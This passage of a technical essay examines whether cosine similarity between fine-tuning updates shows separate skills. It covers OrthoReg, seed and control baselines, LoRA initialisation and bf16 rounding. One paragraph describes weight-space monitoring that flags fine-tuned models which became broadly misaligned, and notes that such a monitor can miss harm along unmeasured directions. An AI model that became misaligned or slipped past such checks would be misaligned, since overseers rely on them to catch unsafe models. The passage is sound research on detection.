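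To explain what pre-training contributes, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel. For a network with a single output, J(x) is a vector with one entry per weight, and the kernel is the inner product

$$k(x, x') = J(x) \cdot J(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the output on x. If the kernel is near zero whenever x and x′ come from different tasks, training on one task barely changes the outputs on the other. In a CLIP model trained on the satellite images of RESISC45, the functions that make up the kernel's predictions had much larger values on those images than on pictures of cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caution that such localisation helps separate tasks but isn't always necessary.

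Liu and colleagues use the same kernel to connect disentanglement with the angle. Plain gradient descent in the tangent space, starting from a zero update, makes each update a weighted sum of the Jacobians on its own training inputs. If task t has inputs x_i with weights a_i, and task j has inputs x′_k with weights b_k, then

$$\tau_t \cdot \tau_j = \sum_i \sum_k a_i\, b_k\, k(x_i, x'_k).$$

When the kernel is near zero between the two tasks, so is the inner product. One can also group the terms differently:

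$$\tau_t \cdot \tau_j = \sum_i a_i \,\big(J(x_i) \cdot \tau_j\big).$$

The bracket is the interference that task j causes on one of task t's training inputs. In this setting, the inner product of the updates is a weighted sum of the interference, which supports the view by linking geometry closely to behaviour. If there is no interference, the cosine must be zero. But a zero cosine doesn't show that there is no interference, because some inputs need a higher output and others a lower one, so the sum has both positive and negative weights and its terms can cancel. The relation also fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each model weight separately.

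The link is somewhat stronger for preferences. In DPO, a_i is replaced by a weight on each preference pair, which is always positive because every pair pushes the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one. To first order, a cosine of zero between the helpfulness and verbosity updates therefore means that the verbosity update does not change the weighted average of the helpfulness margins. This fits the stable helpfulness accuracy in Erdogan's TS-DPO mixtures. Individual margins could still change a lot if the increases and decreases cancel out.

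But localisation can't explain why preference updates are orthogonal, because helpfulness and brevity apply to the same prompts. The kernel between a prompt and itself is the squared length of J(x), which is large. If the two updates are orthogonal, it is more likely because training on the two datasets changes the answers in unrelated ways, so positive and negative terms in the updates' inner product cancel.

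### From specialised features to orthogonal updates

Liu and colleagues set out the most complete theory behind the view. They start from a single linear layer with weight matrix W and columns w₁, …, w_d. If h is the layer's input, column k computes the number

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h,$$

which they treat as a feature. For each task t they collect in a set I_t all the features that affect the network's output on that task's inputs. Task-feature specialisation is the property that the sets of different tasks have no members in common. In a perfectly specialised network, classifying cars and classifying handwritten digits would rely on different features within the same layer.

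Their first theorem is that specialisation is sufficient for weight disentanglement, under the linear approximation. The interference of task j on an input x from task t is a sum over columns:

$$J(x)\,\tau_j = \sum_k (\tau_j)_k \cdot \nabla_{w_k} f(x;\theta_0),$$

where (τ_j)_k is the change that training on task j makes to column k. Take any column. If task j uses its feature, task t doesn't, so the output on x does not depend on that column and the gradient is zero. If task j doesn't use the feature, training on task j has no reason to change the column, and (τ_j)_k is zero. Every term vanishes, so there is no interference.

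The two updates also change different columns, so they are orthogonal. This is the simple core of the geometric view, and it's correct.

The corollary that Liu and colleagues emphasise concerns something else, the weights of the original model before any fine-tuning. It states that columns for different tasks are perpendicular to each other, so w_k · w_l = 0 when task t uses feature k and task j uses feature l. The proof goes through the correlations between features. If the entries of the layer's input have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with each other, then

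$$\operatorname{Cov}(z) = W^\top W,$$

and two columns are perpendicular exactly when their features are uncorrelated. It then remains to show that features of different tasks are uncorrelated.

Both steps need more than specialisation. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption about the inputs by pointing to normalisation layers. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one, but it doesn't remove correlations between entries across inputs.

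They argue for the other step by contradiction. They suppose that a feature of task t is correlated with a feature of task j, and treat this as if changing the second feature would also change the first, so that task t would depend on a feature of task j after all. But the layer computes both features in parallel from the same input, so changing one doesn't change the other. For example, features for wheels and road markings would be correlated in street photographs even if one task used only wheels and the other only road markings. Specialisation therefore implies orthogonal updates, but it implies orthogonal columns in the original model only with further assumptions.

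This theory also has a problem when tasks share prompts, because the set I_t depends only on the inputs of task t, not on which behaviour is rewarded. Helpfulness and brevity trained on the same prompts therefore have the same set of features, so task-feature specialisation fails for any network that responds to its input.

### Reasoning back from orthogonality to specialisation

The theorem and the corollary start from specialisation. A researcher who measures an angle has to reason in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues call orthogonality a clue to disentanglement, and make the case for it with Bayes' theorem. Let A be the event that a model has specialised features, B that it is weight-disentangled and C that its weight columns are orthogonal. If A guarantees C, then

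$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P(A)}{P(C)}.$$

Since P(C) is less than 1, observing orthogonality raises the probability of specialisation. Under the further assumption that B and C are independent in models without specialised features, it raises the probability of disentanglement too:

$$P(B \mid C) = q + (1-q)\,P(A \mid C),$$

where q is the probability of disentanglement in a model without specialised features.

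This is valid, but the size of the effect depends on how common orthogonality is. Suppose 10% of models have specialised features, and all of these have orthogonal columns. If 20% of all models have orthogonal columns, observing them in a model raises the probability that it has specialised features from 10% to 50%. If 95% of models have them, the probability rises only to 10.5%. Liu and colleagues need orthogonality to be unusual. They call its emergence "non-trivial", but they don't estimate how often it occurs without specialisation.

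Liu and colleagues' evidence is the distribution of angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16, which peaks sharply at 90° in nearly all matrices of the transformer blocks. In the last four blocks, the mean angles they report lie between 89.92° and 90.06°. A mean of 90° does not distinguish these matrices from random ones, whose angles also average 90°. The width of the peak could distinguish them, but random columns also have a narrow peak. The cosine between two random columns of 768 entries, the width of this model, is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, so most angles fall within two degrees of 90°.

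In some of the matrices, the columns cannot all be orthogonal. One of the two matrices in each MLP block has 3,072 columns with 768 entries each, and a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. The lowest possible root-mean-square cosine between 3,072 such columns is about 0.031, and random columns have a value of 0.036. A peak at 90° in this matrix therefore does little to distinguish a well-organised network from random numbers.

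Liu and colleagues also write that ideal specialisation "rarely holds" in practice, which makes P(A) small. If P(A) is 1% and 20% of models have orthogonal columns, finding such columns in a model raises the probability that it is specialised to 5%. If a real model such as CLIP has nearly orthogonal columns without being specialised, orthogonality can arise in other ways.

### The OrthoReg penalty

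Since real networks share features between tasks, Liu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require specialisation. OrthoReg adds a penalty to the training loss of each task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\lVert (\Delta W^{(l)})^\top \Delta W^{(l)} - I \big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where ΔW⁽ˡ⁾ is the update to layer l, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The entry in row k and column m of the matrix product is the inner product of columns k and m of the update. The penalty is therefore zero only if all columns of the update are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. These are columns within one task's update, and the penalty makes no reference to any other task.

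A second theorem is meant to explain why the penalty should nevertheless reduce interference between tasks. It starts from the size of the interference and replaces the angle between τ_j and the Jacobian with the angle between the two updates:

$$|J(x)\,\tau_j| \approx \lVert \tau_j \rVert \,\lVert J(x) \rVert \,|\cos(\tau_j, \tau_t)| .$$

The penalty then bounds the length of τ_j. On this argument, it also makes the cosine close to zero, because two independent updates with orthogonal columns are very likely to be almost perpendicular.

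The replacement is valid only if J(x) points along τ_t for a typical input of task t. To show this, Liu and colleagues assume that the Jacobians of a task's inputs all lie close to their average, and that each example pushes the output in the same way. Together, these assumptions would make classification impossible. If all images in a task had the same Jacobian, any update would change their outputs by the same amount in the linear approximation, so the model could not learn to label a Ford and a Toyota differently. It has to learn from the differences between the Jacobians, so the update should point along those differences rather than along the average Jacobian.

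The argument about angles has a gap too. It models the updates of two tasks as independent random matrices, though both come from training the same network on data that may be related, and Ilharco and colleagues found higher cosines for related tasks. Independence already makes large matrices nearly perpendicular, whether or not their columns are orthogonal. For two random matrices with m rows and d columns, the typical cosine is

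$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,d}}$$

when all entries are independent, and it is exactly the same when the columns of each matrix are orthonormal. Liu and colleagues claim that the orthonormal matrices are much more likely to be nearly perpendicular, but their argument for this is informal, and the variances don't bear it out. The theorem's conclusion comes from the assumption of independence.

The penalty might also lower the cosine without removing what the tasks share. Ordinary updates often have a few strong singular directions, and related tasks may share them. An update with orthonormal columns is equally strong in all its singular directions, so a few shared ones contribute much less to the inner product.

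The penalty can increase the length of the update as well as limit it. A column of length ℓ contributes (ℓ² − 1)² to the penalty, and this contribution falls as ℓ rises from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning starts with an update of zero, so the penalty initially pushes the columns to grow. A square matrix with 768 orthonormal columns has a total length of √768, or about 28, regardless of the task. The strength of this effect depends on λ, which Liu and colleagues chose from between 0.1 and 100 using validation data.

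### Results on eight image tasks

Liu and colleagues tested OrthoReg on the same eight tasks. In the table, merged accuracy is the average accuracy of the model with all eight updates added. The last column is merged accuracy divided by normalised accuracy, an estimate of the average accuracy of the eight single-task models. Each cell shows the value without OrthoReg, then the value with it.

| Training method and model | Merged accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) | Implied single-task accuracy (%) |
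|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, ViT-B-32 | 70.32 → 73.41 | 77.56 → 93.93 | 91 → 78 |
| All weights, ViT-L-14 | 84.07 → 88.23 | 89.19 → 100.08 | 94 → 88 |
| Tangent space, ViT-B-32 | 74.68 → 76.35 | 85.27 → 91.81 | 88 → 83 |
| Attention only, ViT-B-32 | 78.07 → 80.87 | 86.99 → 99.76 | 90 → 81 |
| LoRA on attention, ViT-B-32 | 73.84 → 76.00 | 84.29 → 86.10 | 88 → 88 |
| LoRA on attention, ViT-L-14 | 87.02 → 89.16 | 93.33 → 95.50 | 93 → 93 |

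OrthoReg improved the merged model in all of these cases, so it is useful to anyone who wants one model for several tasks. It also adds little training time. On the Cars dataset with ViT-L-14, ordinary fine-tuning took 158 minutes, OrthoReg took 177 and tangent-space fine-tuning took 281.

The normalised accuracies are more dramatic, and Liu and colleagues describe values of 100% or more as the functional realisation of ideal disentanglement. But normalised accuracy can rise because the merged model gets better or because the single-task models get worse. For ViT-B-32 with all weights trained, the gap between the single-task models and the merged model shrank from about 20 points to about 5, mostly because the single-task models lost about 12 points. The merged model gained only 3.

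These single-task figures are approximate because the appendix defines normalised accuracy as the average of eight ratios, one for each task, and dividing one average by another doesn't recover the average single-task accuracy exactly. Liu and colleagues do not list the single-task accuracies, so the estimates for the models with OrthoReg can't be checked directly. For the ordinary models, Ilharco and colleagues measured 90.2% on ViT-B/32 and 94.0% on ViT-L/14, close to the estimates of 91% and 94%. The approximation would have to be far worse with OrthoReg to explain a drop of 12 points.

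One would expect such a drop if the penalty forces updates to be longer or more spread out than their tasks need. Liu and colleagues' scaling may add to the effect. They multiply the sum of the eight updates by whichever factor between 0 and 1 works best, but apply each single-task model's update at full strength. If an update is too long, scaling it down could reduce the damage in the merged model but not in the single-task model.

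The LoRA results are better evidence for the view. The estimated single-task accuracy hardly changed, while the merged model gained about two points on both ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14, so the penalty seems to have reduced interference without harming the single-task models. But full column orthogonality, which the theorem requires, can't explain this reduction, at least if the penalty applies to the product BA. With rank 16, for example, an update's 768 columns lie in a 16-dimensional space, where at most 16 of them can be mutually perpendicular.

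The theory also doesn't explain why the gains depend on which layers are trained. In a separate comparison on ViT-B-32, OrthoReg raised merged accuracy by 2.25 points when LoRA trained only the attention blocks, but lowered it by 0.27 points when LoRA trained only the MLP blocks. On the two larger models, the gain for MLP blocks was about 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention blocks carry more of the task-specific information, but the theorem treats all linear layers alike.

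The angles changed as Liu and colleagues predicted. With ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-B-16, they found high similarity between several pairs of updates, and OrthoReg brought the cosines much closer to zero. Ilharco and colleagues described updates for the same eight tasks as typically close to orthogonal, so such descriptions depend heavily on what the updates are compared with. OrthoReg also changes the length of the updates and often the quality of the single-task models, so we can't tell from the gain in merged accuracy how much the angles contributed.

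Liu and colleagues also report that OrthoReg improves forgetting. In their main example, they trained only the attention blocks of ViT-L-14 and then subtracted the update, requiring ImageNet accuracy to stay above 95% of its original value. Accuracy on the target task fell to 24.85% without the penalty and 14.67% with it. But the results for the ordinary update, 24.85% on the target and 76.42% on ImageNet, are exactly the same when the limit on ImageNet accuracy is lowered to 90% or 80%. The ordinary update had apparently reached the largest scaling factor that the researchers tried while ImageNet accuracy was still above the limit. A larger factor might have closed much of the gap, which fits the suspicion that OrthoReg's updates are simply longer.

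### Uses in alignment

Despite these weaknesses in the theory, the view has led to practical methods for controlling language models. The most direct application is the preference vectors of Liang and colleagues. Their separate updates for helpfulness and harmlessness combined well at full strength. The view predicts this result, but small updates may combine well for other reasons, such as staying close to the starting weights, where the linear approximation holds.

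During training, *OrthAlign* (2025) confines the updates for different preferences to orthogonal subspaces of the weights, so that progress on harmlessness should not undo progress on helpfulness. If the method works, it supports the claim that orthogonal updates are useful. But because it imposes orthogonality, it can't show that updates which happen to be orthogonal after ordinary training control separate functions.

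Weight steering uses update directions differently. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. The difference between the two updates is a direction for that behaviour, which they can add to the model or subtract from it, for example to make the model less sycophantic. They also propose using such directions for monitoring. They found preliminary evidence that the cosine similarity between a direction for malicious behaviour and the update from a new fine-tuning run helps to identify models that have become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task.

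This result gives some support to the idea that weight directions have behavioural meaning. But the warning sign is a raised cosine with a direction whose effect the researchers already know, much like the raised cosines between the digit datasets. A fine-tuned model with a cosine near zero may still be unsafe, because its update could cause harmful behaviour along a direction that nobody has measured.

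## The view that a low cosine means little without a baseline

Two updates with a raised cosine usually share something, as the updates for different digit datasets do. Sceptics of the geometric view argue that a cosine near zero does not similarly show that two updates share nothing. Random vectors have cosines near zero, and so, in some set-ups, do two runs of the same training on the same data. A low cosine between the updates for helpfulness and brevity is evidence that the two behaviours are separate only if behaviours that are not separate would have had a higher one, and checking this takes further training runs.

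### What chance alone gives

Take a fixed vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and a second vector whose d entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their inner product then also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second vector's length is close to √d. The cosine between them therefore has a typical size of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

In the 1B model that Erdogan used, an attention block has about 10.5 million weights, so the typical cosine between two random vectors of that size is 0.0003. An MLP block has about 50.3 million, which lowers the typical cosine to 0.00014. A cosine of 0.02 between two updates is about 65 times the chance level for the attention block and about 140 times the level for the MLP block, but it looks like zero on a plot with an axis from −1 to 1.

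This baseline is probably too narrow, because real updates are not spread evenly over all dimensions. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 instruction examples. The strongest singular direction of the update accounted for 4.2% of its squared length on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices of the same shapes. The rest of the update's squared length was spread over a long tail of weak directions.

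The baseline widens if updates concentrate in the *same* directions regardless of the task. Concentration alone does not widen it. If each update had a few strong directions, chosen at random and independently of the other's, the typical cosine between two m × n matrices would still be 1/√(mn), although unusually large values would be more common.

For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is the product g hᵀ, where h is the vector that enters the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Plain gradient descent adds up many such products, so the update's input directions come from the vectors h. If these vectors lie mostly along the same few directions for all kinds of text, updates for unrelated tasks will share those directions. Altaf's measurements are consistent with this: the 16 strongest output directions of an instruction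 update and of a Python code update had a subspace overlap of 0.20, five times the value for random subspaces.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that updates for unrelated tasks vary independently along a set of perpendicular directions, with variance λᵢ along direction i. The typical cosine is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

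When all the variances are equal, k equals d and the earlier result holds, but k is much smaller when most of the variance lies in a few directions. If k is 2,500, the typical cosine between updates for unrelated tasks is 0.02, the same value that was 65 times the chance level in an attention block. Estimating k for a real model would require updates for many unrelated tasks, so one pair of preferences isn't enough to determine which comparison is right.

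A random update can also be nearly orthogonal to a model's real update and still damage its performance. Altaf took the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, which is the base model plus its real post-training update, and added a random update of the same size as the real one to every attention and MLP matrix. Such a random update is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to the real one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. Part of the drop came from rambling, since the damaged model reached its length limit on 72% of the problems. On the rest, it was right 28% of the time, compared with 66% for the undamaged model. The update was large, about 13% of the size of the base weights, and smaller random changes do much less harm, as Ilharco and colleagues found for CLIP.

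### Two runs of the same training

A more demanding baseline comes from running the same training twice with different random seeds. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* while comparing training methods. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve maths problems, using a larger model's solutions to about 40,000 problems. All methods used the same solutions and trained rank-32 LoRA updates on the attention matrices only.

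Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the solutions. RFT imitates only the correct ones, and RIFT weights them by whether they are correct. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it. DPO instead trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers compared the products BA, so the ambiguity of the LoRA factors doesn't affect their cosines:

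| Pair of updates | Cosine |
|---|---|
| SFT and RFT, same seed | 0.98 |
| SFT and DFT, same seed | 0.57 |
| Same method and seed, learning rates a factor of 10 apart | about 0.55 |
| Same method, two seeds, highest learning rate | 0.36 |
| Same method, two seeds, lowest learning rate | 0.07 |
| SFT and DPO, same seed | 0.06 |

Changing the seed changed the update's direction much more than switching from SFT to RFT did. At the lowest learning rate, the updates from two runs of the same method were about as close to orthogonal as the updates from SFT and DPO.

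To check whether the two seeds had found different solutions, Nikolich and colleagues moved along the straight line between their updates,

$$\Delta W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_1 + \alpha\,\Delta W_2 ,$$

and measured the loss on the way. A peak between the ends, known as a loss barrier, would suggest that the two updates rely on incompatible changes. There was no barrier, and the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that the two seeds are functionally the same solution. That is plausible, but the missing barrier is weak evidence for it. Two small updates that stay near the starting weights, where the network is roughly linear, could mix without a barrier even if they did different things.

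SFT and DPO did differ in function. On GSM8K, the original model scored 94.0%, the DPO model about 94% and the SFT model 87.6%, so SFT on these solutions made the model worse at these problems while DPO left its performance about the same. The DPO model's hidden states also differed strongly from those of two of the other trained models in the later layers. Nikolich and colleagues also report a loss barrier between RIFT and DPO, but this is less convincing. The three loss values they give, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, rise steadily towards DPO, while a barrier would be a peak in between. Their loss measure also assigns higher loss to models that write long solutions before the answer, as the DPO model does.

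### Why the same cosine can have opposite causes

The singular directions explain how a pair of runs with the same function and a pair with different functions can have nearly the same cosine. Suppose that each update has only one singular direction, so that it measures the input along v and writes the result along u, with u and v of length 1. The inner product of two such updates is

$$\langle u_1 v_1^\top,\; u_2 v_2^\top\rangle = (u_1\cdot u_2)\,(v_1\cdot v_2).$$

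The cosine is therefore the product of two other cosines, one between the output directions and one between the input directions. If either is near zero, the product is too.

Between the two seeds, the strongest output directions agreed at 0.99 and the strongest input directions at 0.07, which gives a product of 0.07. Between SFT and DPO, the output directions agreed at only 0.11 and the input directions at 0.66 to 0.70, which gives a product of 0.07 to 0.08. This is a rough check, because the real updates have more than one direction and these agreements are averages over 144 matrices, but the products are close to both measured cosines. The cosine is about equally low whether the updates differ mainly in the inputs they respond to, as with the two seeds, or mainly in the output directions they write along, as with SFT and DPO.

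The disagreement between seeds comes from the way LoRA starts. Let G be the gradient for the full weight matrix at the starting weights. At the first step, B is zero and A is random. The gradient for A is then BᵀG, which is zero, so A doesn't move, while B moves to −ηGAᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The update after one step of gradient descent is

$$\Delta W = BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A .$$

G depends on the model and the data, so it is the same for both seeds if they see the same examples. AᵀA keeps only the part of the input that lies in r random directions, which change with the seed. The output directions come from G and recur in every run. For inputs with n entries, the expected cosine between two seeds' updates is about r/n, which is 0.0125 when r = 32 and n = 2,560.

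The measured values are higher, presumably because A also changes after the first step. A larger learning rate changes A more, which would explain why the cosine between seeds rose from 0.07 to 0.36 as the learning rate increased.

The random start can't explain the low cosine between SFT and DPO, because Nikolich and colleagues gave all methods the same initial A. This pair should be compared with another pair that shares a seed, such as SFT and RFT, and by that standard its cosine of 0.06 is strikingly low. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 examples for the other methods. A tenfold change in learning rate alone lowered the cosine between two SFT runs to about 0.55. Nikolich and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the objective from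 that of the optimiser settings.

### Orthogonal weights, similar predictions

Clearer evidence that near-orthogonal updates can do the same job comes from brain research. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes text, sound and video, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the television series *Friends* and several films. They trained rank-16 LoRA updates on the attention matrices with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs.

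The average cosine between two updates was 0.026, but the changes they made to the original model's predictions correlated at 0.934. The agreement built up gradually through the network. For a single matrix, the changes in output on real inputs had a cosine of 0.151. The changes in hidden states had a cosine of 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen and 0.860 at layer 32, where a final trained map turns the hidden states into predictions.

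The updates were large enough to matter, since their largest singular values were 60% to 80% of those of the original matrices. The part of the predictions that differed between seeds made up about a tenth of a prediction's size and had practically no correlation with the measured brain activity. Like Nikolich and colleagues, Ying and colleagues blame the random A, which they say changes little in training. They conclude that one should compare such updates by the activations they produce.

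Seeds made little difference to behaviour in another LoRA experiment too. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) trained rank-4 updates for three image-text models on satellite images and textures, then transferred what each model had learned to the others. They repeated this with three seeds, which changed the initial factors and the order of the training data. Across seeds, accuracy after the transfer had a standard deviation of 0.23 points on satellite images and 0.13 on textures, while the gains over the unedited models were about 35 and 9 points respectively.

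The cosine between seeds puts a ceiling on the cosine that one can expect between tasks. Write the update for task a as s_a + n_a, where s_a is the part that recurs in every run and n_a is specific to the seed. Suppose that the seed-specific parts are perpendicular to everything else, as random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. The cosine between two runs on task a is then

$$\rho_a = \frac{\lVert s_a\rVert^2}{\lVert s_a\rVert^2+\lVert n_a\rVert^2},$$

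and the cosine between runs on tasks a and b is

$$\cos(\tau_a,\tau_b)=\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}\;\cos(s_a,s_b).$$

If both tasks have a seed baseline of 0.026, as in the brain experiment, the cosine between them can't exceed 0.026, even if their recurring parts point in the same direction. A value of 0.02 would then indicate strong similarity. If the seed baseline is close to 1, the measured cosine needs almost no correction.

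Published baselines cover nearly this whole range. In Liang and colleagues' set-up, DPO updates for the same preference had a cosine of about 0.998 across seeds, so a low cosine between two preferences would be informative there. The formula does not apply to two LoRA runs that share their initial A, because their seed-specific parts are related. This partly explains why SFT and RFT came out so close together, and shared training data is probably another reason. When Nikolich and colleagues used online GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model learns from its own solutions, the update had a cosine of only 0.025 with SFT despite the same seed.

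### Preference training without a preference

A second run on the same task shows how much the update varies. Testing whether an update's direction is related to the behaviour of interest requires a control that keeps the training the same but removes that behaviour. Altaf built such a control for DPO.

Altaf trained two models from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same 10,000 preference pairs, for the same amount of training. For one of them, the control, he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model trained on the original labels ranked the preferred answer higher 65% of the time, and a second run with the original labels reached 74%. The control scored 51%, no better than guessing.

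Altaf then measured the subspace overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of the updates. The table also shows Altaf's comparisons between other kinds of training data, including Wikipedia articles with the words of each article shuffled. All runs trained the full attention and MLP matrices without LoRA.

| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |
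| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Instructions and Python code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Python code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Real DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | – |
| Real DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.27 | – |

The real DPO update overlapped with the control almost exactly as much as it did with a second real DPO update. Real and control updates also had the same length and nearly the same distribution of singular values. Altaf concludes that, at this strength of preference learning, almost none of the update's shape or direction comes from learning the preferences.

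The match between 0.27 and 0.28 may be partly a coincidence. The second real run used a different data sample and a different seed, while the control used the same pairs as the first run. Sharing those pairs could have raised the control's overlap by about as much as swapping the labels lowered it.

Subspace overlap also differs from a cosine in a way that matters here. An update and its exact negative have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1. Near the start of DPO training, pair i pushes the weights in a direction d_i, and swapping its labels reverses the push. With plain gradient descent, the real update and the control are therefore roughly

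$$\tau \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \tau' \approx \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, a_i d_i,$$

where the weights a_i are positive and ε_i is −1 for swapped pairs and +1 for the others. Their inner product is the sum of ε_i a_i (d_i · τ), which averages to zero over random swaps. The two updates consist of the same ingredients and can have the same strongest directions, but their cosine should be close to zero. Altaf's control is thus a strong warning about subspace overlap and a much weaker one about cosines.

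Altaf acknowledges other limits. The DPO experiment covers one small model, which learned the preferences only modestly, and two seeds give only a rough bound on the variation between runs. The control still shares the unswapped half of its labels with the real run. The overlap doesn't show which directions the updates share or what those directions do.

### Rounding in stored weights

Rounding in the stored weights can distort an update before anyone computes an angle. Developers usually release models in bf16, a number format with only 8 significant bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size changes only if a single step moves it by more than about 0.00006. Optimisers in the Adam family move a typical weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the lowest Erdogan used, a training program that stores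 its weights in bf16 would round away every such step.

This happened in Altaf's first round of experiments, in which 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and kept the weights in a more precise format in later runs. For models that others have released, the original weights may not be available. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The SFT and DPO checkpoints share 39% of their attention and MLP weights exactly, and the DPO and final reinforcement-learning checkpoints share 52%. In Altaf's simulation of the rounding error, only 13% of the singular directions of the first update and 3% of those of the second were stronger than anything that rounding alone could produce.

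Rounding often pushes a cosine towards zero. Independent rounding errors in the two fine-tuned models lengthen both updates but add almost nothing to their inner product. If each error is as long as the true update, the measured cosine is half the true one. Rounding can also raise the cosine if both models started from a precise checkpoint but the researcher subtracts a rounded copy of it, because the copy's error then enters both updates. Altaf recommends counting the unchanged weights, which takes almost no computation, before interpreting an update.

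### Similar tasks and shared histories

If orthogonal updates indicated separate skills, LoRA adapters, which are updates that can be attached to a model and removed, should point in similar directions when their tasks are similar. They often don't, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, treat this as an engineering problem. They want a provider to keep one large adapter per subject area in memory and load only a tiny correction for each customer. They argue that averaging finished adapters from the same area fails because separate training runs reach distinct, unaligned solutions. They instead train the tasks' adapters together with a shared one, adding a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between each task's adapter and the shared adapter.

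Their baseline experiments suggest that similar tasks don't need separate directions. Before any fine-tuning, one of the language models they tested solved 3.9% of GSM8K and 6.7% of SVAMP, both sets of maths word problems. Training a separate rank-1 adapter for each task raised these scores to 49.7% and 63.3%. A single rank-1 adapter trained on merged datasets reached 48.1% and 65.0%. A rank-1 adapter has one input direction and one output direction per matrix, so one pair of directions served both tasks about as well as a pair for each. If two separately trained adapters for these tasks were orthogonal, that would reflect the training runs more than the skills.

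Nikolich and colleagues give a more extreme example. They trained the same model on the same kind of maths problem with online GRPO and with a close variant, online DAPO. The two updates had a cosine of −0.16, even though the resulting models scored 93.7% and 93.3% on GSM8K. But both scores are close to the original model's 94.0%, and the GRPO update was about a tenth as long as the SFT update, so perhaps neither run changed the model much.

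A shared training history has the opposite effect and can make unrelated updates look alike. Suppose that a developer trains a model on task 1 and then continues on task 2. The second stage adds a step δ, but measured from the original weights, the final model's update is τ₁ + δ. If δ is perpendicular to τ₁ and equally long, then

$$\cos(\tau_1,\;\tau_1+\delta)=\frac{\lVert\tau_1\rVert^2}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\,\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\tau_1\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71 .$$

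The high cosine comes entirely from the shared first stage, and a shorter second stage makes it higher. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights, the DPO step 0.4% and the reinforcement-learning step 0.3%. The SFT model's and the final model's updates from the base model must therefore have a cosine of at least about 0.997, whatever DPO and reinforcement learning did. Comparing what two stages taught the model requires measuring each stage's update from the checkpoint where that stage began.

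That checkpoint is not always easy to find. Altaf first compared the OLMo 2 1B SFT model with the main release of its base model and found a cosine of 0.00 between their full weights, so the two did not share a random initialisation. The real parent was the final checkpoint of an earlier training run, available only on a separate branch, and its cosine with the SFT model was 0.995. The difference between the SFT model and the wrong base still had a distribution of singular values much like that of a real fine-tuning update. Subtracting the wrong parent from two fine-tuned models would add the same large error to both updates and make them appear almost parallel.

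### What cosines can still show

Defenders of the geometric view can reasonably reply that the most dramatic seed experiments used LoRA. Full fine-tuning has no random matrix A, so every run starts from the same weights, and the seed typically changes only the order or choice of training examples. Erdogan's updates had no LoRA factors either, so the explanation for the orthogonal seeds in the maths and brain experiments doesn't apply to the preference experiment.

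Altaf's full fine-tuning runs partly support this reply. Updates from two seeds on the same kind of data shared more of their strongest directions than updates for different data did, and far more than random subspaces would. But even with full fine-tuning, their overlap was at most 0.51, so judging the overlap between two tasks against a maximum of 1 would make the tasks look more separate than they are.

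How separate the updates look against the right ceiling depends on the model. On a scale where random subspaces score 0 and two seeds of the same task score 1 on average, the overlap between the instruction and Wikipedia updates is about 0.67 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 0.23 for SmolLM2-360M. The updates are therefore mostly shared in Qwen and mostly distinct in SmolLM2, even though both models were trained on the same two kinds of data with the same optimiser settings. The raw overlaps, 0.22 and 0.13, are both low and show little of this difference.

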